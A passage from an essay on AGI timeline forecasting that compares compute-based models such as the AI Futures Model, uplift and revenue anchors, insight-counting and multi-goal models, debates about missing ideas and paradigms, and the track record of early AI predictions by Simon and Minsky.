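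The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, considers the record of compute-based forecasting surprisingly good. It points to Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who around 2000 each predicted AGI for the late 2020s. It is too early to judge those predictions, and Moravec's first date passed without the AI he predicted, even though the hardware he expected had become available.

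### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its own model in December 2025. It forecasts when AI will reach several milestones, most importantly the Automated Coder. An AI qualifies when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is narrower than transformative AI, but the group expects it to speed up all later progress.

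The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by software efficiency S:

E = C · S

Effective compute is the amount of raw compute a company would have needed to build an equally good model with its old methods. If the company trains with ten times the compute and its methods have become ten times as efficient, its effective compute has grown a hundredfold.

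To find how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, the group based its estimate on a measurement of existing systems instead of on the brain. METR, a research organisation that tests AI, times skilled professionals on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a professional two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. The same curve also gives a stricter 80% horizon.

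In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The AI Futures Project converts the release dates on that trend into amounts of effective compute. It then extends the trend to the horizon it thinks an Automated Coder needs to estimate the effective compute required.

The forecast depends heavily on whether the horizon's doubling time stays constant. Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of one hour and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. The horizon must then double about eleven times, which takes 44 months if each doubling takes four months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is 27 months. If each takes 10% more, it is 74 months.

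The paper favours a line that bends upwards, arguing that if AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, the horizon must eventually reach infinity. In the example with shrinking doublings, it does so after 40 months. The argument is reasonable but gives little indication of when the bend begins. Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings put the milestone in 2029, or in 2034 with a straight exponential line and everything else unchanged.

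### How automation feeds back

The AI Futures Model does more than extend a line. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the coding in AI research, which lets a company run experiments faster. A second ability, research taste, determines how much it learns from each experiment. Taste means choosing promising directions and interpreting results well. Multiplying taste by the rate of experiments gives research effort, R, and software efficiency then grows according to

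dS/dt = R · S^(1−β)

The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. If β is 0.5 and software has become 100 times more efficient, the same effort produces a tenth of the former growth rate. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more of the research and raises R. The outcome depends on whether R grows fast enough to make up for the added difficulty.

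The Superhuman AI Researcher is the milestone after the Automated Coder. It is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. From then on, taste matters most, because extra coders mostly wait for experiments to finish. If each doubling of effective compute brings more than β doublings of taste, progress keeps accelerating through better taste alone until it nears physical limits. This happens in 38% of the simulations that use the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors.

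METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written by Thomas Kwa, cuts the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight and drops the time horizon altogether. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · [log(C·S) − log E₅₀])

Here L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which f is one half, v sets how quickly f rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 without reaching it. The exponents α and ζ describe how much research output increases with extra labour and compute.

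Dividing L by (1 − f) represents people moving to the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when it does 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. But α is about 0.2 in the middle of Kwa's range, so a hundredfold gain in labour multiplies research output by only about 2.5. In his simulations, compute growth contributes more to research output than labour growth does.

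Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, even though he deliberately left out faster possibilities, such as a horizon that bends upwards. The date is most sensitive to β and v. He concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. The first exception matters because many sceptics expect progress to stall. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from what he calls educated guesses, and he doubts that anyone can test it on past data, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

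Small choices about how to model the feedback can move a forecast by years. The group's previous model, published with its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, put a similar coding milestone in 2027 or 2028. The new model puts it three to five years later. About two years of that shift came from a smaller estimated boost from early automation. The old model did not properly account for diminishing returns, and it had a bug in how it interpolated the speed-up between existing AI and the milestone. The group says these modelling improvements changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

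### The forecasts of 2026

The dates then moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that progress in coding had been faster than they expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because he was impressed by a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months, before any feedback.

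| Median for an Automated Coder | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid 2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid 2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give the August figures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assuming that companies go as fast as the technology allows. They revised the figures again in November.

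The August update describes the time horizon as an anchor with "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will bend, and Kwa had found that this setting alone could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049. The horizon is also becoming harder to measure. Longer tasks cost more to build and to time with human professionals, and Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR might all but give up measuring it by 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 METR itself was finding the abilities that matter for AI research harder to measure.

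Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement. The one they like best is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If u is today's uplift, u* the uplift at the milestone and D the doubling time, the wait is

D · log₂[(u* − 1) / (u − 1)]

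Kokotajlo's central guesses are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, adds less than four months. This low sensitivity to the threshold is an advantage of using uplift rather than the time horizon.

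The formula's weakest input is now the present uplift. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which the authors think is probably an overestimate. The formula gives May 2029 if uplift starts at 1.2 and September 2027 if it starts at 4. The doubling time is also uncertain. Staff surveys suggest about three and a half months, but Kokotajlo uses five, partly in deference to colleagues who think growth is slower. A doubling time of ten months moves the date to early 2030.

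The other new anchor is revenue. The group made a crude version of this forecast in December 2025, when the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and their revenue was growing roughly fourfold annually. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The group admitted that there is something silly about this extrapolation, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

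All three anchors give similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only a little encouraging, because each anchor extends a period of unusually fast growth and feeds the same model of inputs and feedback. A slowdown in compute or an error in that model would affect all three.

### Where the chance is

These models are deterministic, so one value for each parameter gives one arrival date. To get a spread of dates, modellers draw thousands of sets of values from ranges they consider plausible and run the model on each set. The probability of arrival by 2030 is the share of runs that cross the threshold by then. This probability reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the threshold and the growth rates.

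Suppose AI becomes transformative when effective compute has grown by some number of orders of magnitude from today, and a forecaster divides her probability among five possible values for that number. In this example, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for four years. The growth rate may then stay the same, halve as money and electricity run short, or double because AI automates research.

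| Growth required | Probability | Years at a steady pace | Years if growth halves | Years if growth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 15% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 25% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 25% | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 20% | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | 15% | 12 | 20 | 8 |

If growth continues at a steady pace, the median wait is six years and the chance of arrival within ten years is 85%. If growth halves, the median wait is eight years and the chance is 65%. If it doubles, they are five years and 100%. Faster growth also narrows the range of likely arrival dates, because the same uncertainty about the threshold corresponds to fewer years of growth. If growth stopped after year four, the chance of arrival would stay at 40%.

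Fast growth squeezes a wide range of possible thresholds into a narrow range of dates, and this is the best defence of a threshold model against the complaint that its threshold is a guess. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an Automated Coder or whether it would need a horizon of a hundred years. The two horizons differ by a factor of 1,200, but if the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches them less than three and a half years apart. Cotra's anchors, by contrast, spread over seventy years because her inputs grew slowly and her range of thresholds was enormous. The defence depends on fast growth continuing to the upper end of the range.

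A cumulative-progress model can still include chance events. Kokotajlo considered giving each year some probability of a new paradigm that changes the slope of the trend. This would add a hazard rate to the model, so the arrival date would remain uncertain even if we knew every parameter.

### Which input?

The other half of the objection is that forecasters may be measuring the wrong thing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave this view new support in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The article responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. According to a Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the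 main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

That is at most about 330 times the compute behind GPT-3, for models that are far more capable. Anyone who had set a threshold in raw compute and tracked only that would have badly underestimated the progress. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. However, Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that "most" is compatible with Anthropic's biggest models having used more.

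The modellers reply that effective compute already includes algorithms. In most simulations of the AI Futures Model, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI. Kaplan's finding therefore weakens a forecast like Moravec's much more than one like Kokotajlo's. Compute also remains important under this finding, because developers need it for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from attempts at tasks. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

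The reply is correct, but it makes inputs harder to measure, and ease of measurement was part of their appeal. Modellers with the right records can count chips and operations, but they have to infer software efficiency from how well AI systems perform. Effective compute is therefore partly a measure of capability, and projecting it is closer to extending a trend in benchmark scores than to tracking the growth of something that can be counted directly.

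Pretraining loss does not solve the problem either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning had raised capability without lowering the loss.

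Simply multiplying compute by software also ignores that some algorithms help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones four times as efficient. If much progress depends on scale in this way, research without more compute would achieve less than past trends suggest. He expects the effect to be small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time. He also asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

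The share of recent progress that depends on compute also matters for the feedback loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best evidence so far on whether the loop has started. According to Cotra's (2026) summary, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Outsiders cannot check that explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

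Cotra calculates that software progress must more than double in pace for AI to produce such a doubling through software alone, because compute also contributes to effective compute. With Kwa's growth rates of 2.6-fold a year for compute and fivefold for software, software must improve about 2.6 times as fast, measured in orders of magnitude per year. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must speed up by roughly the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra puts the required labour speed-up at four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now because the easier improvements have been made. She notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

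Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, credits AI with less of that acceleration than METR does, which estimated 80%. A company whose researchers have become much faster has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and once Tadepalli accounts for that extra compute, the share due to AI itself falls below half. Both accounts fit the past year but lead to different forecasts. If AI labour caused most of the acceleration, it could continue even when spending on chips levels off, whereas if experiment compute caused most of it, progress will slow when growth in the compute supply does.

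## Arrival as a series of missing ideas

More chips and faster experiments bring transformative AI closer only if researchers know roughly what to build. Many sceptics think they don't, because some ideas about intelligence are still missing. On this view, progress accumulates because researchers keep the ideas they find, but the date depends partly on chance because nobody can schedule a discovery. A forecaster who knew how many ideas were missing and how often researchers find one could model the wait with an Erlang distribution, but nobody knows how many are missing.

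### Counting past insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, tried to learn something about the number from history. It compiled a dated list of the insights behind current AI. *More Insight Timelines* notes that the list goes back to China's Han dynasty. An insight here means an advance in understanding that makes machines more capable without using more resources, so a larger data centre does not count.

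Epoch AI describes how the group turned the list into a forecast. It took the discoveries since 1945 that were at least as significant as the LSTM, a neural network design from the 1990s that can retain information over long sequences, and fitted a straight line to them. The user then guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. If that share is q, and they took T years at a steady pace to get there, the remaining wait is

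T · (1 − q) / q

If we ignore work before 1945, T is 81 years in 2026. Someone who thinks researchers have found 90% of the insights should expect to wait nine more years. At 50% the wait is 81 years, and at 10% it is 729.

The share is a guess, so the model uses a probability distribution over it. Users can draw the distribution themselves or take one from the Pareto family. Epoch AI gives the resulting chance of transformative AI as 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The probability reaches 10% in 2060, and the median arrival date is after the year 3000.

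Those dates depend more on the Pareto distribution than on the list. If insights arrive steadily, a Pareto distribution over the total number required gives the same kind of curve as Lindy's law. After T years without success, the chance of still waiting after t more years is (T/(T + t))^a. Starting in 2018 with T = 73 and an exponent a of one quarter, this gives 4% by 2030, 9% by 2050, 17% by 2100 and a median shortly after 3100, which is close to Epoch AI's figures. But an exponent of one quarter also implies an even chance that researchers had found less than a sixteenth of the insights they needed. A list of past discoveries can't support that, because it contains only insights already found. With an exponent of one half, the lowest value that Davidson considers reasonable in his equivalent model, the median moves to about 2237.

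The straight line is also questionable. Epoch AI notes that it is too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. A field can also make discoveries more often while each one adds less. Epoch AI's staff gave the Median Group's model 3% of their combined weight among model-based forecasts, compared with 50% for Cotra's.

### Several goals instead of one

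Davidson avoids listing insights. In an extension of his trial-counting model, he splits AGI into several independent goals, such as human-level vision, language and planning. Each has its own prior of the kind he used for AGI as a whole, and AGI arrives when researchers have met them all. If they have an even chance of meeting any one goal within M years, the chance that they meet all k goals within n years is

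(n / (n + M))^k

Adding goals without changing M would make AGI harder. Davidson wants to isolate the effect of having several goals, so he makes each one easier to keep the chance of AGI in the first century of research at 25%. M is then 299 years for a single goal and 99 years for each of two goals.

Moving from one goal to two lowers the chance of AGI in the first year of research from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 10,000, and the chance over the first decade from 3.2% to 0.8%. Davidson finds these lower early probabilities more realistic, because the original model makes AGI more likely in the first year than in any later one, whereas AGI surely had a better chance of arriving in 1970 than in 1957.

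The forecast for 2036 changes little with the number of goals, rising from 4.2% with one goal to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The forecaster knows that AGI had not arrived by 2020 but does not know how many goals researchers had met by then. With two goals, the formula gives a 56% chance that only one was left and a 44% chance that both were. Researchers have an 8.9% chance of finishing by 2036 if one goal was left and a 0.8% chance if both were, so the weighted average is 5.4%. This is slightly above 4.2% because Davidson keeps the total probability for the first century fixed, so lowering the probability in the early decades raises it in later ones.

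He also simulated goals that researchers must meet in sequence, at most one a year, and found the same effect but stronger. With ten goals, the yearly chance of AGI takes about fifty years to overtake the single-goal model's, and by then the two are within a factor of about two.

The forecast changes greatly when a forecaster claims to know which goals remain. Davidson's example uses Laplace's rule, which gives each goal a generous 50% chance of being met in its first year, and then assumes 64 years of failure.

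| Goals still unmet in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |

The number of goals researchers have already met does not affect the forecast. Even if they had met 997 out of 1,000, the chance of AGI by 2036 would still be 0.8%, because the goals are independent, so success at one is no evidence that the next is easy. Davidson admits that this is fairly unrealistic.

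The table's low probability for a sceptic's three missing abilities rests on the assumption that researchers have been failing at each of them since 1956. Davidson mentions the alternative that they have been trying for only about five years, but does not calculate the result. By the same formula, each ability then has a 16/22, or 73%, chance of being achieved in the next sixteen years, and all three together have a 38% chance, about fifty times the figure in the table. A sceptic's list of missing abilities is therefore weak evidence for a late date unless researchers have also worked hard on those abilities for a long time.

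### An unknown number of ideas

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with fellow AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas and that people have found few of them. Evolution found them through an enormous search that tested whole organisms over whole lifetimes.

He had set out this "conceptual" view of AGI in 2023. The ideas he means are on the scale of gradient descent (the method that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors), universal computation or probability distributions. Such ideas come mostly from a few exceptionally original thinkers, and many can come only after an earlier one. He gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% chance over the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075, but he had little confidence in these numbers. He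 defined AGI as AI that affects the world as humanity does, by working out how to work things out, which is a more demanding standard than most.

If he were to build a model, he wrote, he might start with a mixture of Erlang distributions and stretch it according to how many people do original research. The mixture deals with the unknown number of ideas. Each possible number k has its own Erlang curve, which the forecaster weights by the probability w_k that exactly k ideas are missing. The stretching replaces calendar time with the number of ideas that researchers can expect to find. If there are n(u) original researchers at time u, and each finds ideas at rate λ, the expected number by time t is

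Λ(t) = λ · ∫₀ᵗ n(u) du

and the chance that AGI has not arrived is

S(t) = Σ w_k · e^(−Λ) · [1 + Λ + … + Λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

In this formula, doubling the number of researchers halves the wait for each idea. Benson-Tilsen expects a smaller speedup, because many new researchers work on similar things and extra people can barely speed up ideas that must come in order.

Benson-Tilsen gives the same answer to Shulman, who argues that the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high now because compute is growing quickly through the range of amounts AGI might require. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning provided that every necessary input is growing, but he thinks the supply of original thinkers is growing slowly.

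An example shows how much the unknown number of missing ideas matters. Suppose researchers find one missing idea every five years on average. One forecaster is sure that three are missing, while another considers every number from one to six equally likely.

| Years from now | AGI so far, if three ideas are missing | AGI so far, if one to six are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 5 | 8% | 17% |
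| 10 | 32% | 33% |
| 20 | 76% | 63% |
| 30 | 94% | 84% |

The two forecasters give nearly the same probability that AGI arrives within the next ten years. But the uncertain forecaster's probability for the first year is almost thirty times the other's, and nearly all of it comes from the one-in-six chance that only one idea is missing. Her forecast also has a longer tail, because six ideas might be missing.

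Her hazard rate is also flatter, starting at 3.3% a year and reaching 4.9% after ten years and 7.2% after twenty. For the forecaster who is sure that three ideas are missing, it starts at zero and reaches 8% after ten years and 12% after twenty. Uncertainty about the number of ideas therefore makes a series of discoveries look more like a yearly lottery. "Nobody knows how many ideas are missing" is also a poor argument for ruling out AGI soon. To give it a very low chance in the next few years, a forecaster needs some confidence that several ideas are missing or that they come slowly.

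### Retrying without limit

In the 2025 dialogue, Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the AI companies' current research would produce AGI by 2030. Demski gave a 60% chance of AGI by that date.

Demski's main reason was that the companies had already changed their methods twice when the old ones approached a limit. Early language models learned only to imitate human text, so they could hardly become better than the people who wrote it. With ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI added training on human judgements of the model's answers, which raised the limit to whatever people can recognise as good. In September 2024 it introduced reasoning models, which practise on problems whose answers a computer can check and can in principle go well beyond human performance on them. Demski saw no reason to expect fewer changes in the next four years than in the last four.

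An audience member at an earlier debate between the two had compared this optimism to whack-a-mole, because Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness of language models but another would always appear. Demski replied that companies can play this game with "infinite retries", since a failed experiment does little harm and they can try something else. They also don't need to fix every weakness, since AI that is good enough to speed up AI research can help with the rest.

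The ability to retry makes eventual success likely, but not quick. To argue that it will be quick, Demski relies on the two changes of method, which suggest about one important idea every two years. Benson-Tilsen would not count either change as the kind of idea that is missing. He compares the missing ideas to discoveries that most researchers never make and a lucky one makes once in a career, and he doubts that automating routine work would more than double the rate at which people find them. (He also rejects the inference that AGI must be close because nobody can name an obstacle.) The two disagree about the rate largely because they disagree about what counts as an idea. The Median Group faced the same problem when it drew up its list.

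Benson-Tilsen asked whether Demski's forecast gave the same 10% chance every year, like repeated draws from one urn. Demski instead expected the yearly chance to drop after 2030, because investment in computing clusters could not keep growing at its present rate. If nothing extraordinary had happened by then, he would also take that as evidence against deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which all these systems depend. He compared progress to water rising behind a dam whose height he and Benson-Tilsen disagreed on. His forecast is therefore mostly a threshold model, in which new ideas keep adding to progress.

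### Original work by AI

In 2025 Demski and Benson-Tilsen at least agreed that language models did badly on novel problems. Demski had found that a model could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook, but made basic mistakes when asked to apply it in a new way. He thought that better training and larger models would probably fix this, while Benson-Tilsen considered it a sign that essential ideas were missing. Later, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models still had not really solved problems that required creativity.

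Mathematical results from 2026 have overturned that premise, so a late date for AGI can no longer be defended by saying that models fail at new problems. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős that AI disproved in May, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September, and hundreds of other solutions in October. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

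These results do not so clearly refute a narrower claim by Benson-Tilsen. He distinguishes proving something new from originating a concept that mathematicians then find interesting and use, which he said would be a fairly strong sign of general intelligence. It is too early to tell whether the Riemann proof contains such concepts. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof only as millions of lines of code for the proof-checking language Lean, without a paper to explain it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

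De Toffoli and Duede conclude that such proofs give people no insight. That may be true of what readers have understood so far, but the proof may still contain new ideas that nobody has extracted. The human contribution is also unclear. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, which leaves open who had the ideas at the beginning. In August, Anthropic announced a lesser result, a by-product of an attempt on the same problem, and described Claude as extending mathematicians' ideas.

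Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI, because a computer can check every step. Benson-Tilsen thinks the abilities AI still lacks take a long time to show and are hard to score. AI research falls between the two in how easily results can be checked. Researchers can test whether a new method works by running an experiment, though this takes time and compute. Demski regards the ability to test methods this way as a reason capabilities are comparatively easy to advance.

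The 2026 results probably matter more for the speed of discovery than for the number of missing ideas. Benson-Tilsen's late median depends on a shortage of original thinkers. If AI can supply some of the ideas, n(u) in the formula no longer depends only on how many gifted people enter the field. In the example of one idea every five years, doubling the rate raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 32% to 76% for the forecaster who is sure that three ideas are missing, and from 33% to 63% for the one who is unsure.

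### Nine years since the transformer

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander grants the sceptics' premise that language models will never become AGI and that somebody must invent a new paradigm, but denies that this puts AGI far in the future.

Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to current models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in long chains of thought in 2024. He then asks how large a change the sceptics think is necessary. Yann LeCun expects AGI to use deep learning but not language models, which suggests a change about as large as the transformer. Gary Marcus thinks AGI will combine deep learning with something else, which may require a larger change.

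Nine years have passed since the transformer, so by Lindy's law the median wait for a comparable advance is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For a change as large as deep learning, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. A sceptic who expects one more paradigm should therefore give it a 25% chance of arriving by about 2030.

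One objection is that later paradigms may be harder to find. Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers as they age, and that AI has gained them exceptionally fast, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. Another objection is that a new paradigm might need years of development, just as five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. He replies that companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have.

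It is fair to ask whether the list was a free choice. Alexander picked the landmarks in 2026, when everyone knew which inventions had mattered. The transformer began as a method for machine translation, and few people in 2017 could have known that it would start a new era. The date he counts from makes a large difference:

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | Median wait |
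|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chains of thought | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |

Alexander's conclusion does not depend on Lindy's law. Using the average rate of landmarks, and ignoring the time since the last one, gives dates only a little later than his. The first four entries on his list, from neural networks to the transformer, span about seventy years. At a constant rate of four in seventy years, the median wait for another is twelve years, with a 25% chance of one within five. If only the first three are large enough to count, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance within seven. The conclusion does depend on the list, however. If only deep learning was a real change of paradigm, there has been one event in seventy years, and the median wait is nearly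 fifty years.

Hindsight could also make the estimate too late. If researchers recognise a paradigm only years after its invention, someone may already have published the next one.

The weaker step in Alexander's argument is from a new paradigm to AGI. None of the six landmarks indisputably produced AGI on its own, and a seventh might not either. Suppose paradigms arrive at a constant rate with a median wait of nine years. If AGI needs one more, it has a 21% chance of arriving within three years. If it needs two, the chance is 2% and the median wait is 22 years. The argument is therefore effective against someone who thinks one large idea is missing, but much less so against Benson-Tilsen, who thinks several are.

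Alexander also expects companies to avoid risky new paradigms as long as larger language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he thinks they will spend a few months testing the proposals that already exist and then continue from where they left off. This assumes, optimistically, that the existing proposals are good enough. But if companies hardly look for a replacement while the current method works, the nine years since the transformer are a poor guide to how long a serious search would take.

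## Claims that all the pieces are in place

Alexander's sceptics think that one paradigm is missing, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that several ideas are. Others have said that nothing is missing, and prominent researchers have made versions of this claim since 1957. Some thought they already had the method and only needed to apply it. Others thought the method needed only more computing power, or one more ingredient, such as common sense. Critics usually answered by naming something essential that machines lacked, and many of the critics' claims have failed too.

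### The method is known

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, told operations researchers in 1957 that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He wrote the talk with Allen Newell, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the version they published in 1958.

Simon and Newell distinguished well-structured problems, which can be put into numbers and solved by a known procedure, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a policy on sick leave, which make up most of what executives do. They said they now had "the elements of a theory" of how people solve ill-structured problems using heuristics, or rules of thumb that guide a search. They had a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems, and other groups had machines that played fair checkers and designed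 small electric motors. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few", but he expected machines to handle the full range of human problems within a "visible future".

He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, critics would accept a computer's music as having aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

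Simon's chess prediction took forty years to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, though someone with a stricter standard for "important" might not count the theorem prediction as fulfilled until the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Nobody can date the music prediction, because Simon never said which critics had to approve. His psychology prediction has not come true. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) credits him only with the chess prediction.

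In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. They have held up fairly well as statements about what computers would eventually do, but they were useless as ten-year forecasts, since the best of them was off by thirty years.

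The mathematician Richard Bellman had seen the difficulty at once. His letter to the journal, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), advised forecasters, "Never make negative predictions." One good chess program is enough to refute a prediction that computers will never play well, but a prediction that they will can be refuted only if it includes a deadline.

Simon's most famous forecast was that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, found it in a text from 1960 and thinks people exaggerate it. In the same passage, Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, in face-to-face services and in some kinds of problem solving,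 so he may not have meant AGI. The technical claim was still wrong, because in 1980 machines could not do most human work at any price.

The best-known quotation is probably unreliable. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a Stanford robot, quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Darrach adds that colleagues found this optimistic and estimated fifteen. Minsky denied the quotation, wrote a long rebuttal and later called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser also found clear errors in the article, which misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and says the robot could explore the moon for months at a time, though it could barely get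 down a straight corridor.

The predictions that Minsky is known to have made were less extreme but still wrong. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

These men were not typical of their field, but their forecasts are remembered because they were bold and people quoted them. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Even near the height of the early optimism, about three-quarters of respondents expected to wait more than two decades.

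These able researchers got it wrong partly because they treated chess as a sample of intelligence in general. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that understanding the essence of great chess playing would take them to the core of human thought. Programs did master chess, but little else followed. By 1982, AI researchers had a name for this mistake, the "first-step fallacy". People who make it see a simple program work and assume that more of the same will lead to a machine with useful intelligence.

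### Only scale, or only one ingredient

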